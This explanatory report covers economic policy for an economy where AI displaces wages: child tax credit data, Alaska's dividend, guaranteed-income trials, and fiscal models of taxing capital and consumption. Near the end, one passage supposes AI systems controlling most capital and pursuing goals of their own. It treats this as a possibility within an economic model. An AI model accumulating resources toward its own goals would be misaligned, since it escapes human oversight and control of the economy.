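| Earnings in 2021 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit under the old rules | $4,000 | $2,745 | $1,125 | $0 |
| Credit under the 2021 rules | $7,200 | $7,200 | $7,200 | $7,200 |
| Increase | $3,200 | $4,455 | $6,075 | $7,200 |

A parent whose earnings fell from $40,000 to zero for the whole year lost the entire credit under the old rules but none of it under the 2021 rules, which paid that parent $600 a month for half the year.

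Congress let the expansion expire, and the phase-in returned in 2022. The 2025 budget law raised the maximum credit but kept the phase-in. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities estimates that 19 million children under 17 still can't get the full amount.

### How much of the fall in child poverty was due to the credit?

Child poverty fell from 9.7 percent in 2020 to 5.2 percent in 2021, the lowest rate on record, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Expansions to Child Tax Credit Contributed to 46% Decline in Child Poverty* (2022). These rates use the supplemental poverty measure, which counts tax credits and food aid as income. The advocacy group First Focus noted that the rate rose to 12.4 percent, or nearly 9 million children, in 2022.

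The government has since found coding errors in the poverty thresholds behind these figures. *Revising Supplemental Poverty Measure Estimates from 2019 to 2024* (2026) reports that the corrected poverty rates for the whole population are 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points lower for 2019 to 2023, with no meaningful change in the trend. The rates for children probably changed little too.

Burns and Fox (2022), in *The Impact of the 2021 Expanded Child Tax Credit on Child Poverty*, calculated that the credit lifted 2.9 million children out of poverty in 2021. Under the old version of the credit, about 2.1 million of them would have been poor, and the child poverty rate would have been roughly 8.1 percent, about 3 points higher than it was. Child poverty had been 13.7 percent in 2018, so most of the fall by 2021 had other causes, mainly stimulus checks, larger unemployment benefits and extra food aid.

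The credit would have reduced child poverty more once that other aid ended. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Record Rise in Poverty Highlights Importance of Child Tax Credit* estimates that continuing the expansion would have lowered the 2022 child poverty rate by 4 percentage points, to about 8.4 percent, compared with a 3-point reduction in 2021. The effect was smaller in 2021 because stimulus checks had already lifted some children above the poverty line. EconoFact's *The Child Tax Credit’s Potential to Reduce Child Poverty* (2026), a memo by members of a National Academies committee, reports the committee's estimate that the effect of the EITC and child credit on child poverty in 2021 would have been three to four times as large without the other pandemic programs.

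### Families the IRS could not find

The IRS automatically paid most families that had filed a recent tax return. Many of the poorest families had not filed one because they owed no income tax, so they had to learn about the credit and register online. EconoFact reports that more than 80 percent of eligible people received the credits, and that take-up was lower among Hispanic and low-income families.

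HeraldNet's *Tax credit sent child poverty to record low in 2021* reports an estimate by researchers who had modeled the policy that full take-up would have lifted another 1.6 million children out of poverty, about three-quarters as many as the expansion lifted.

A parent who has just lost a job is easy to pay this way, because last year's tax return has the family's address and often a bank account number, but one who has been out of work for years may have no recent return. If wages disappeared permanently, tax records would gradually become less useful unless people with no income had a reason to keep filing.

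### Would parents stop working?

In October 2021 the economists Kevin Corinth, Bruce Meyer and two co-authors predicted that a permanent version of the expansion would lead 1.5 million parents, or 2.6 percent of working parents, to stop working. Because of the lost earnings, they expected child poverty to fall by 22 percent instead of 34 percent, and deep poverty not to fall at all.

Their argument depends mostly on the phase-in. Under the old rules, the parent in the table gained $2,745 in credit by taking a $20,000 job. Under the 2021 rules, the parent got the full credit with or without the job, so the participation tax rate on that job was about 14 points higher. How many parents leave work depends on how strongly they respond to this change. The evidence for a strong response comes largely from past expansions of the EITC, but Henrik Kleven attributes much of the rise in single mothers'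 employment in the 1990s to welfare reform and a booming economy, and if he is right, the forecast is too high.

Studies of the 2021 payments found little change in employment. Elizabeth Ananat and colleagues (2022) used household surveys from April to December 2021 to compare adults whose families stood to gain different amounts. They found small, statistically insignificant differences in employment.

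That result doesn't refute the forecast, which was about a permanent credit. The monthly payments lasted six months, and few parents would give up a steady job for money that might stop in December. Many may not have known that the credit no longer phased in with earnings, especially since half of it arrived only the following spring. Some effects of a permanent change would take years to appear, such as new parents staying at home longer. In 2021, school closures, other pandemic aid and a record number of job vacancies also affected parents' decisions.

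The National Academies committee had to rely on simulations for the same reason. According to EconoFact, the committee's model implied that the 2021 expansion on its own increased the number of poor children once predicted job losses were included, possibly because other aid had left few children for the credit to lift out of poverty that year. When the committee simulated permanent expansions, predicted job losses made the fall in child poverty somewhat smaller but did not reverse it. According to an article in The Fulcrum, a permanent credit would reduce total employment "very modestly", with a larger effect in poor families.

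### Alaska's dividend

Alaska's dividend has lasted long enough to avoid the problem of a temporary payment. In 1976, when oil production was about to grow quickly, voters created the Alaska Permanent Fund to invest part of the state's oil royalties. The fund held $65.1 billion in September 2020. With a few exceptions, anyone who has lived in the state for at least a year can apply, and children get the same amount as adults. State law ties the dividend to the fund's investment income over five years, so a bad year for oil need not reduce it.

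Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, studied the dividend's effect on work from 1982 to 2014. Nearly everyone in Alaska receives it, so they had no comparison group within the state. They built one from other states, a method called synthetic control:

effect = Alaska's employment rate − weighted average of other states' employment rates

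They chose the weights so that the average matched Alaska's employment, age structure, education and industries in the five years before the first dividend. Most of the states used were in the West, including Utah, Wyoming and Washington. If this "synthetic Alaska" closely matches the real one before 1982, a later gap between them may be due to the dividend. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, they repeated the calculation 1,836 times, mostly for states and years in which no dividend began.

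The employment rate in Alaska was almost the same as in the synthetic version, with an estimated effect of 0.1 percentage points (95 percent interval, −3.0 to 3.3). The share of people working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher, an increase of 17 percent that came mostly from married women. Some may have cut their hours, and others without jobs may have started working part-time.

These results can't rule out a fall in employment of up to 3 percentage points, which would be a moderate loss of jobs. But the estimate is higher than studies of lottery winners would suggest. From those studies, Jones and Marinescu calculated that the extra income alone should have reduced employment by 1.7 points. They also calculated that employment should have risen by about 1.0 point because Alaskans spend part of the dividend in local shops and restaurants. Together, these effects would reduce employment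 by 0.7 points, which is well within the margin of error.

The money for Alaska's dividend comes mostly from investments outside the state, so a national payment funded by taxes might not boost spending as much. The dividend also averaged only about $3,900 a year per household, which few families could live on.

#### The cuts after 2015

The dividend reached $2,072 per person in 2015. Oil prices had collapsed the year before, and the state government, which relied on oil money and had abolished its income tax in 1980, faced a large deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for dividends, and each resident received $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017, ruling that the legislature must approve the money for dividends every year, regardless of the formula.

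Since then, the dividend has competed with schools and other services for money from the fund. The dividend rose to $3,284 in 2022, when oil was expensive, and had fallen to $1,000 by 2025. The fund could have paid more, but the rest of the state budget still depended on oil, so residents lost part of their dividend when the state economy was weak.

### A thousand dollars a month for three years

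*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of larger payments. The trial followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low or moderate incomes in Texas and Illinois. A lottery assigned 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month, with no conditions, from November 2020 to October 2023. The other 2,000 received $50 a month to encourage them to keep answering surveys. At the start, 58 percent of participants had a job, and average household income was about $29,900 a year.

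The table gives the results from the January 2026 revision. Incomes are per year and exclude the payments.

| Outcome | Comparison group | Effect of the larger payment |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a job | 63% | −4.1 points |
| Weekly hours of work, counting people without jobs as zero | 30.3 | −1.3 |
| Participant's own income | About $33,000 | −$1,800 |
| Household income | About $48,000 | −$3,200 |

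Recipients' households received $11,400 a year more in payments than the comparison group but had $3,200 less in other income, so they were $8,200 better off. Partners cut their working hours by about as much as the recipients did.

Employment fell by 2.3 percentage points in surveys and 6.6 points in employers' reports to the state, which leave out most gig work and self-employment. The 4.1-point figure combines the two. The original 2024 version of the paper reported a fall of 2 points.

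Vivalt and colleagues found little evidence that recipients used the extra time as supporters of cash payments often hope, to find better jobs, study or start businesses. They found no improvement in job quality and could rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but there was no clear increase in the number who did. Those in their twenties may have studied a little more, though the estimate is not statistically significant. Most of the extra time went to leisure, which recipients evidently valued. Their well-being improved in the first year but not after that.

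### Other trials

Most American trials have been much smaller. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted at least 122 between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomized trials with published employment results, the payments raised the share of people with a job by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Only four of the 30 paid 500 people or more, and results from small trials vary a lot by chance.

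*Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for such payments, concludes from more than 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment. It draws partly on participants' own accounts and on studies without random assignment, which are weak evidence for this period because many people out of work in 2020 or 2021 would have found jobs anyway as the economy recovered. The Texas and Illinois trial deserves more weight because it avoids that problem.

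A German trial of similar length, which paid €1,200 a month for three years, got a different result. The payments had essentially no effect on employment and led to a small shift toward part-time work, according to Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), by Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner. They also report lasting gains in mental health. Only about 120 people received the money, all of them living alone, so the trial provides little evidence about parents or couples.

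### If jobs were scarce

The Texas and Illinois trial took place while employers were competing for workers and wages for low-paid jobs were rising quickly. Most recipients who stopped working could probably have kept their jobs or found new ones. If jobs were scarce, somebody else would take a job that a recipient turned down, as happens when unemployment benefits last longer. Total employment would therefore fall by less than the trial suggests. The payments reduced earnings less among people who started below the poverty line than among those who started above it.

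If jobs remained but paid much less, the effect on work could be larger. A payment of $1,000 a month makes it easier to refuse a job that pays $800 a month than one that pays $3,200. No trial has tested this. A trial that pays 1,000 people among millions also can't show what would happen to wages, rents or local spending if everyone were paid.

Finland came closer to testing payments to people who had trouble finding work. In 2017 and 2018 it gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, which they kept if they took a job. The payment was about the same as the basic unemployment benefit, so it mainly changed their incentive to work rather than their income. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2022) found that it lowered the participation tax rate on a full-time job by 23 percentage points, yet recipients worked no more days in the first year than other unemployed people. This suggests that the loss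 of benefits was not the main obstacle to their working.

An experiment in the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl offered the long-term unemployed a guaranteed job instead of cash. Kasy and Lehner report that almost everyone accepted and long-term unemployment nearly disappeared. Participants also had more social contact and more structure in their days, which a cash payment may not provide. The results suggest that many participants had been out of work because nobody would hire them.

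None of the American payments would replace a full-time wage. The table compares what they pay people with no earnings, with yearly amounts divided by twelve.

| Monthly payment | Single adult without children | Single parent with two children under 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 child credit | $0 | $600 |
| Alaska dividend, 2025 | $83 | $250 |
| Texas and Illinois trial | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Even the trial's $1,000 a month is less than a third of the $3,200 that the worker in earlier examples used to earn. Most households in the trial also had wages, so it could not show how well people would manage on the payment alone.

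## How benefits would be paid for as wages shrink

Most governments now get a large part of their revenue by taxing wages, so shrinking wages would make it harder to fund a benefit such as $1,000 a month for every jobless adult. In the United States, state budgets would come under strain early, because payroll taxes supply the unemployment trust funds and many states will soon pay part of the cost of SNAP.

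In an ordinary recession, output falls along with wages. If AI replaced workers, output would probably rise, and much of what employers used to pay in wages would become profit or other income from capital. The country as a whole could then afford to support people who lost their wages. Whether its government could do so at current tax rates depends on how heavily it taxes capital compared with labor and how many people need support.

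### A European budget with a smaller labor share

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, start with an equation for the primary deficit, which is the deficit before interest payments. Every item is a share of value added, roughly GDP before consumption taxes:

deficit = public services − labor tax rate × labor share − capital tax rate × (1 − labor share) − consumption tax rate × (1 − public services) − other items

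The table shows each term for the European Union in 2023, per €100 of value added.

| Term | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Public services, such as health care and education | 0.183 × 100 | €18.30 spent |
| Tax on labor income | 0.370 × 51.9 | €19.20 raised |
| Tax on capital income | 0.196 × 48.1 | €9.43 raised |
| Tax on private consumption | 0.196 × 81.7 | €16.01 raised |

The "other items" are the remaining taxes minus cash benefits and all other spending. The three taxes in the table raise €44.64, which leaves €26.34 after paying for public services. Cash benefits, including pensions, cost €17.60.

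Suppose the labor share falls by 10 points, from 51.9 to 41.9 percent, and nothing else changes. Labor tax revenue drops to €15.50 and capital tax revenue rises to €11.39, so the government loses €1.74. The loss is the difference between the two tax rates, 17.4 points, multiplied by the fall in the labor share. Even if the labor share fell to zero, the loss would be about €9, a little under a third of what the two taxes now raise, provided the government could still collect capital tax at the same rate.

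Growth can make up for this. If value added rises from €100 to €120 while the labor share falls by 10 points, the two income taxes raise €32.27, compared with €28.63 before. But revenue has grown more slowly than the economy, so the government's budget balance improves only if its spending also grows more slowly than the economy.

In the main scenario, capital takes over another 5 percent of the tasks in private industry and another 2.5 percent in public services, and each newly automated task initially costs 20 percent less. If public services expand along with people's demand for them, output rises by 12 percent and the deficit grows by 0.87 percentage points of value added, almost entirely because income shifts from labor to capital. If governments instead keep services unchanged, output rises by 14 percent and the deficit shrinks by 1.54 points. Services could grow by about 7 percent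 without changing the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11 percent.

The size of the effect depends mostly on the gap between a country's tax rates on labor and capital. That gap is 29 points in Slovakia, where the deficit grows by 1.43 points, and about 7 points in Luxembourg, where the deficit grows by 0.41 points.

Limiting increases in cash benefits could also reduce the deficit. Their cost would fall by about 1.5 points of value added if they rose only with wages, and by 2 points if they rose only with prices. Either change would more than cover the 0.87-point increase, but only because people living on benefits would fall behind everyone who owns capital. Benefits would grow by at most 2.8 percent in an economy that grew by more than 12 percent.

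#### What happens to wages and jobs in the model

The labor share falls in this scenario, but wages rise by 2.8 percent because businesses can get as much new capital as they want without driving up its price. When Bastani and colleagues instead hold the amount of capital fixed, wages fall by 9 to 10 percent, and the deficit grows by only 0.47 points, partly because public services cost less when wages are lower.

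In both versions, Bastani and colleagues assume that everyone keeps a job and that benefit claims don't rise, and they acknowledge that this probably makes their estimate too low. If machines replaced 5 percent of EU workers without changing output, and each displaced worker received a benefit worth half the average wage, governments would lose about €0.45 in tax and spend another €1.30 on benefits for every €100 of value added. The total of about €1.75 is twice the increase in the main scenario.

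### US debt when capital gets all the gains

Dynan and colleagues include job losses in the most severe of their four scenarios for the US federal budget. Productivity grows 1 percentage point a year faster than the Congressional Budget Office projects, so GDP is 35 percent higher after 30 years. Over the same period, the unemployment rate gradually rises by 2 points and labor force participation falls by 4. All the additional income goes to owners of capital in the top fifth of the income distribution.

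Federal debt ends up lower than the budget office projects by 49 percent of GDP. If some of the gains went to top earners' wages, it would be lower by 94 percent of GDP.

| Scenario | Tax rate on the additional income | Federal debt after 30 years, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Budget office projection | | 175% |
| All gains go to capital | 15% | 126% |
| Capital and top earners' labor share the gains | 25.9% | 81% |

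Debt is about 101 percent of GDP today, so it would still rise if capital got everything.

The 25.9 percent is the average federal tax rate for the top fifth of households. Dynan and colleagues based the 15 percent on the average of two rates. New investments that earn just enough to be worth making are taxed at about 10 percent. Unusually high profits and income from existing assets are subject to the 21 percent corporate tax and then roughly 9 percent on capital gains, for a combined rate of 1 − 0.79 × 0.91, or 28 percent. An even mix of the two gives 19 percent, which they lowered to 15 percent to allow for tax evasion.

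By the thirtieth year, the additional income is about 26 percent of GDP. The government would collect 6.7 percent of GDP from it at the higher rate and 3.9 percent at the lower one. With interest and the smaller gaps from earlier years, the difference in debt reaches 45 points. In another scenario, productivity growth increases by half as much, but part of the gains goes to top earners as labor income, and debt also ends up 49 points lower. The lower tax rate on capital therefore cancels out the budgetary benefit of twice as much extra growth.

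As in Europe, much of the improvement depends on spending growing more slowly than the economy. In the mildest scenario, where everyone's income rises by the same proportion, debt is 39 points lower, and 30 of those points come from slower growth in spending. For example, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices, so faster economic growth doesn't increase them. Dynan and colleagues warn that this saving may be partly illusory, because Congress has usually kept many kinds of spending roughly stable relative to GDP.

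The severe scenario is also mild compared with a collapse of wages. About 94 percent of the people who would have had jobs without AI still have them, at the pay they would have earned. The losses take 30 years to build up. If labor starts with 60 percent of national income, its share falls to about 44 percent, close to the level the most extreme path in the Anthropic Institute's working paper reaches by 2030.

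Paying $15,000 a year to each of the 10 million people without work would cost $150 billion. If half of today's labor force of 170 million lost their wages, paying them the same amount would cost almost $1.3 trillion. Dynan and colleagues put the cost of paying $15,000 to every American at more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defense and interest. They don't estimate how much more the government would spend on means-tested benefits.

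### What a $15,000 guarantee would cost

Those figures make a means-tested benefit look far cheaper than a universal one, but the advantage shrinks as more people lose their wages. Suppose a means-tested benefit guarantees each of 100 adults $15,000 a year and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, reaching zero at $30,000 of earnings. Everyone with a job earns $50,000 and so receives nothing. A universal benefit would pay $15,000 to all 100 adults.

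| Adults with no earnings | Cost of the guarantee | Cost of the universal payment | Total wages available to tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $150,000 | $1,500,000 | $4,500,000 |
| 50 | $750,000 | $1,500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 100 | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 | $0 |

With 10 people out of work, a 3.3 percent tax on wages covers the guarantee, while the universal payment needs a 33.3 percent tax. With 50 out of work, the rates are 30 and 60 percent. When nobody earns a wage, the two programs cost the same, and a tax on wages can't pay for either.

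Falling pay can also make the guarantee expensive. If all 100 adults kept their jobs but earned only $20,000, each would get $5,000, and the program would cost $500,000.

Supporters of universal payments object that this comparison counts only some of the taxes. A worker who takes a $50,000 job loses the $15,000 guarantee, which costs that worker as much as a $15,000 tax would.

With 10 people out of work, a worker under the means-tested program earns $50,000, pays $1,667 in tax and keeps $48,333. Under the universal program, the same worker pays $16,667, gets $15,000 back and also keeps $48,333. With 50 people out of work, the worker keeps $35,000 under either program. The universal payment appears to cost ten times as much in the first case only because workers pay most of the money to themselves. Under either program, workers in that case give up a total of $150,000, which goes to people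 without jobs.

The objection is right about the cost to workers as a group, but the choice of program still matters to individuals. If one worker earned $20,000 instead of $50,000, that person would end up with about $24,300 under the means-tested program and $28,300 under the universal one. The means-tested guarantee falls by 50 cents for each dollar a worker earns until it reaches zero, while the universal program's flat tax takes 33 cents of every dollar from everyone. Better-paid workers therefore have more reason to cut their hours or hide income under the universal program, and low-paid workers have more reason under the guarantee.

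### From taxing wages to taxing consumption

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider how governments could raise money if machines became able to do essentially all paid work. They begin with the most that a tax on labor could raise. A higher rate brings in more from each hour of work but also leads people to work less. In their model, the maximum is

maximum labor tax revenue ÷ output = labor share ÷ (1 + ε × labor share)

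where ε measures how strongly hours of work respond to after-tax pay. With ε at 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the maximum is 46 percent of output when labor gets 60 percent of income, 18 percent when it gets 20 percent, and 5 percent when it gets 5 percent. To raise the 18 percent, a government would have to tax wages at 91 percent. EU governments raise slightly more than that from labor today with an average rate of 37 percent.

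As labor's share of income shrinks, labor tax revenue would fall as a share of output. It could still rise in absolute terms if AI made the economy much larger, but it would cover a shrinking part of what a richer society might want to spend.

Korinek and Lockwood would replace labor taxes with consumption taxes for as long as people do most of the consuming. A permanent 25 percent tax on spending has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages combined with a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth, because $100 from either source buys only $80 worth of goods. People who live on profits or savings therefore pay the tax too. The tax also doesn't discourage saving, since the rate is the same whether people spend now or later.

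Korinek and Lockwood calculate that replacing every US tax with a single consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 percent. A jobless person with a $15,000 benefit would pay the tax too, and would need $20,625 to buy what $15,000 buys without it. Raising the benefit to that amount needn't add to the government's net cost, because it would collect the extra $5,625 in tax when the person spent the money.

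High rates also encourage people to evade taxes and to do more for themselves, such as cooking at home. For these reasons, Korinek and Lockwood treat taxes on ordinary returns to capital as secondary. They favor heavier taxes on economic rents, which are returns beyond what an owner needs to make an activity worthwhile, such as income from unimproved land or monopoly profits. Taxing true rents doesn't discourage investment, but tax officials may struggle to tell them from rewards for taking risks.

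By the same logic, a government should tax AI services that households buy but not the computers that businesses use to produce things, at least while people are still the main consumers. Senator Wyden's proposal to tax data center operators looks closer to a tax on computers. It would raise money from a growing industry, but it could discourage some of the investment expected to make the country richer.

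A consumption tax works less well in a country whose machines belong to foreigners, because the owners spend their profits elsewhere. Bastani and colleagues consider a case in which foreign investors own all the capital that automation adds. They estimate that if EU governments tax only their own residents' capital income, the deficit grows by 2.9 points of value added, even with no expansion of public services. If governments instead tax capital income where businesses earn it, the deficit grows by between 0.2 and 0.8 points. For a country that buys its AI from American or Chinese companies, the rules on where profits count as earned may matter as much as the tax rate.

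Korinek and Lockwood also discuss whether people should have to work to receive payments when their labor has little economic value. They cite research by Korinek and Megan Juelfs, who found that a work requirement makes sense only if work has benefits that people fail to take into account, such as social contact or political stability. Otherwise people are better off getting the same payment whether or not they work.

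#### Taxing AI systems that own capital

Korinek and Lockwood then consider a more distant possibility, in which AI systems control most of the economy's capital and reinvest nearly everything they produce. This could happen if the systems pursued goals of their own, or if their few human owners already consumed all they wanted. A consumption tax would raise little, so governments would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly.

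They compare the problem to harvesting from a growing tree. Suppose the capital would grow by 20 percent a year without a tax. If the government takes 4 percent of it each year, the capital still grows by about 15 percent, and so do the payments the tax funds. If the government takes half, people get far more in the first year, but the capital shrinks by 40 percent.

In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which Korinek and Lockwood put at about 4 percent a year. It rises to about 11 percent if people are less willing to wait for higher consumption later. The tax would apply to the capital itself as well as to the income from it, so even 4 percent would be a large tax. The model assumes that governments could still collect it from systems that owned nearly everything, which may be harder than setting the rate.

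### Do rich countries already have the answer?

In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, the columnist Matt Bruenig (2026) thinks people are looking for new solutions to a problem that welfare states solved long ago. Capitalist economies pay people for their work and their wealth, but at any time a large part of the population can't work, and a small minority owns most of the wealth. The established remedy is to tax people who have income to pay for generous unemployment benefits, child allowances, education and health care that don't depend on having a job. Bruenig adds that Americans already go from employed to not employed more than 60 million times a year, and that more productive technology makes these programs easier to afford.

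John Thomason, the editor who introduced the essay, points out that most Americans don't have a job at any given time, because they are children, retired or caring for someone. The labor force, which includes people looking for work, is about 170 million, or roughly half the population. So a country in which most people don't earn wages is more familiar than it sounds.

But much of the support for people without jobs now comes from wages. Parents' pay supports most children, and one spouse's earnings often support the other. If a parent's job disappears, the parent and the children may all need public support at once. Payroll taxes also fund most Social Security benefits, and in the European figures, labor taxes raise 43 percent of the revenue from the three main taxes. The programs Bruenig favors could pay people in an economy with few wages, but governments would have to fund them differently.

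Bruenig also supports taxes on particular industries and more public ownership of capital, which would partly address the funding problem. He doubts that a few AI companies will take a huge share of national income, because hundreds of competing models are available and customers can switch easily. If he is right, the gains from AI will be spread among many businesses and their customers, and a special tax on AI companies would raise relatively little. A broad tax on consumption or capital income would reach more of the gains.

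The public seems to prefer jobs to direct payments. Bruenig cites a Blue Rose Research poll in which 54 percent of Americans said the response to AI unemployment should be to create well-paid jobs, while 17 percent preferred direct income support. Dynan and colleagues report a smaller gap in a survey of 12,000 people. When asked about a future in which machines did almost all paid work, 39 percent chose a guaranteed public job and 31 percent chose a monthly payment to every adult.

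Public ownership would give a government income from capital without a higher tax rate. Dynan and colleagues argue that companies would find it harder to avoid paying a public shareholder than to avoid a tax, and that later governments would find public ownership harder to undo. But ownership doesn't guarantee that residents get the money, as Alaska's dividend cuts showed.
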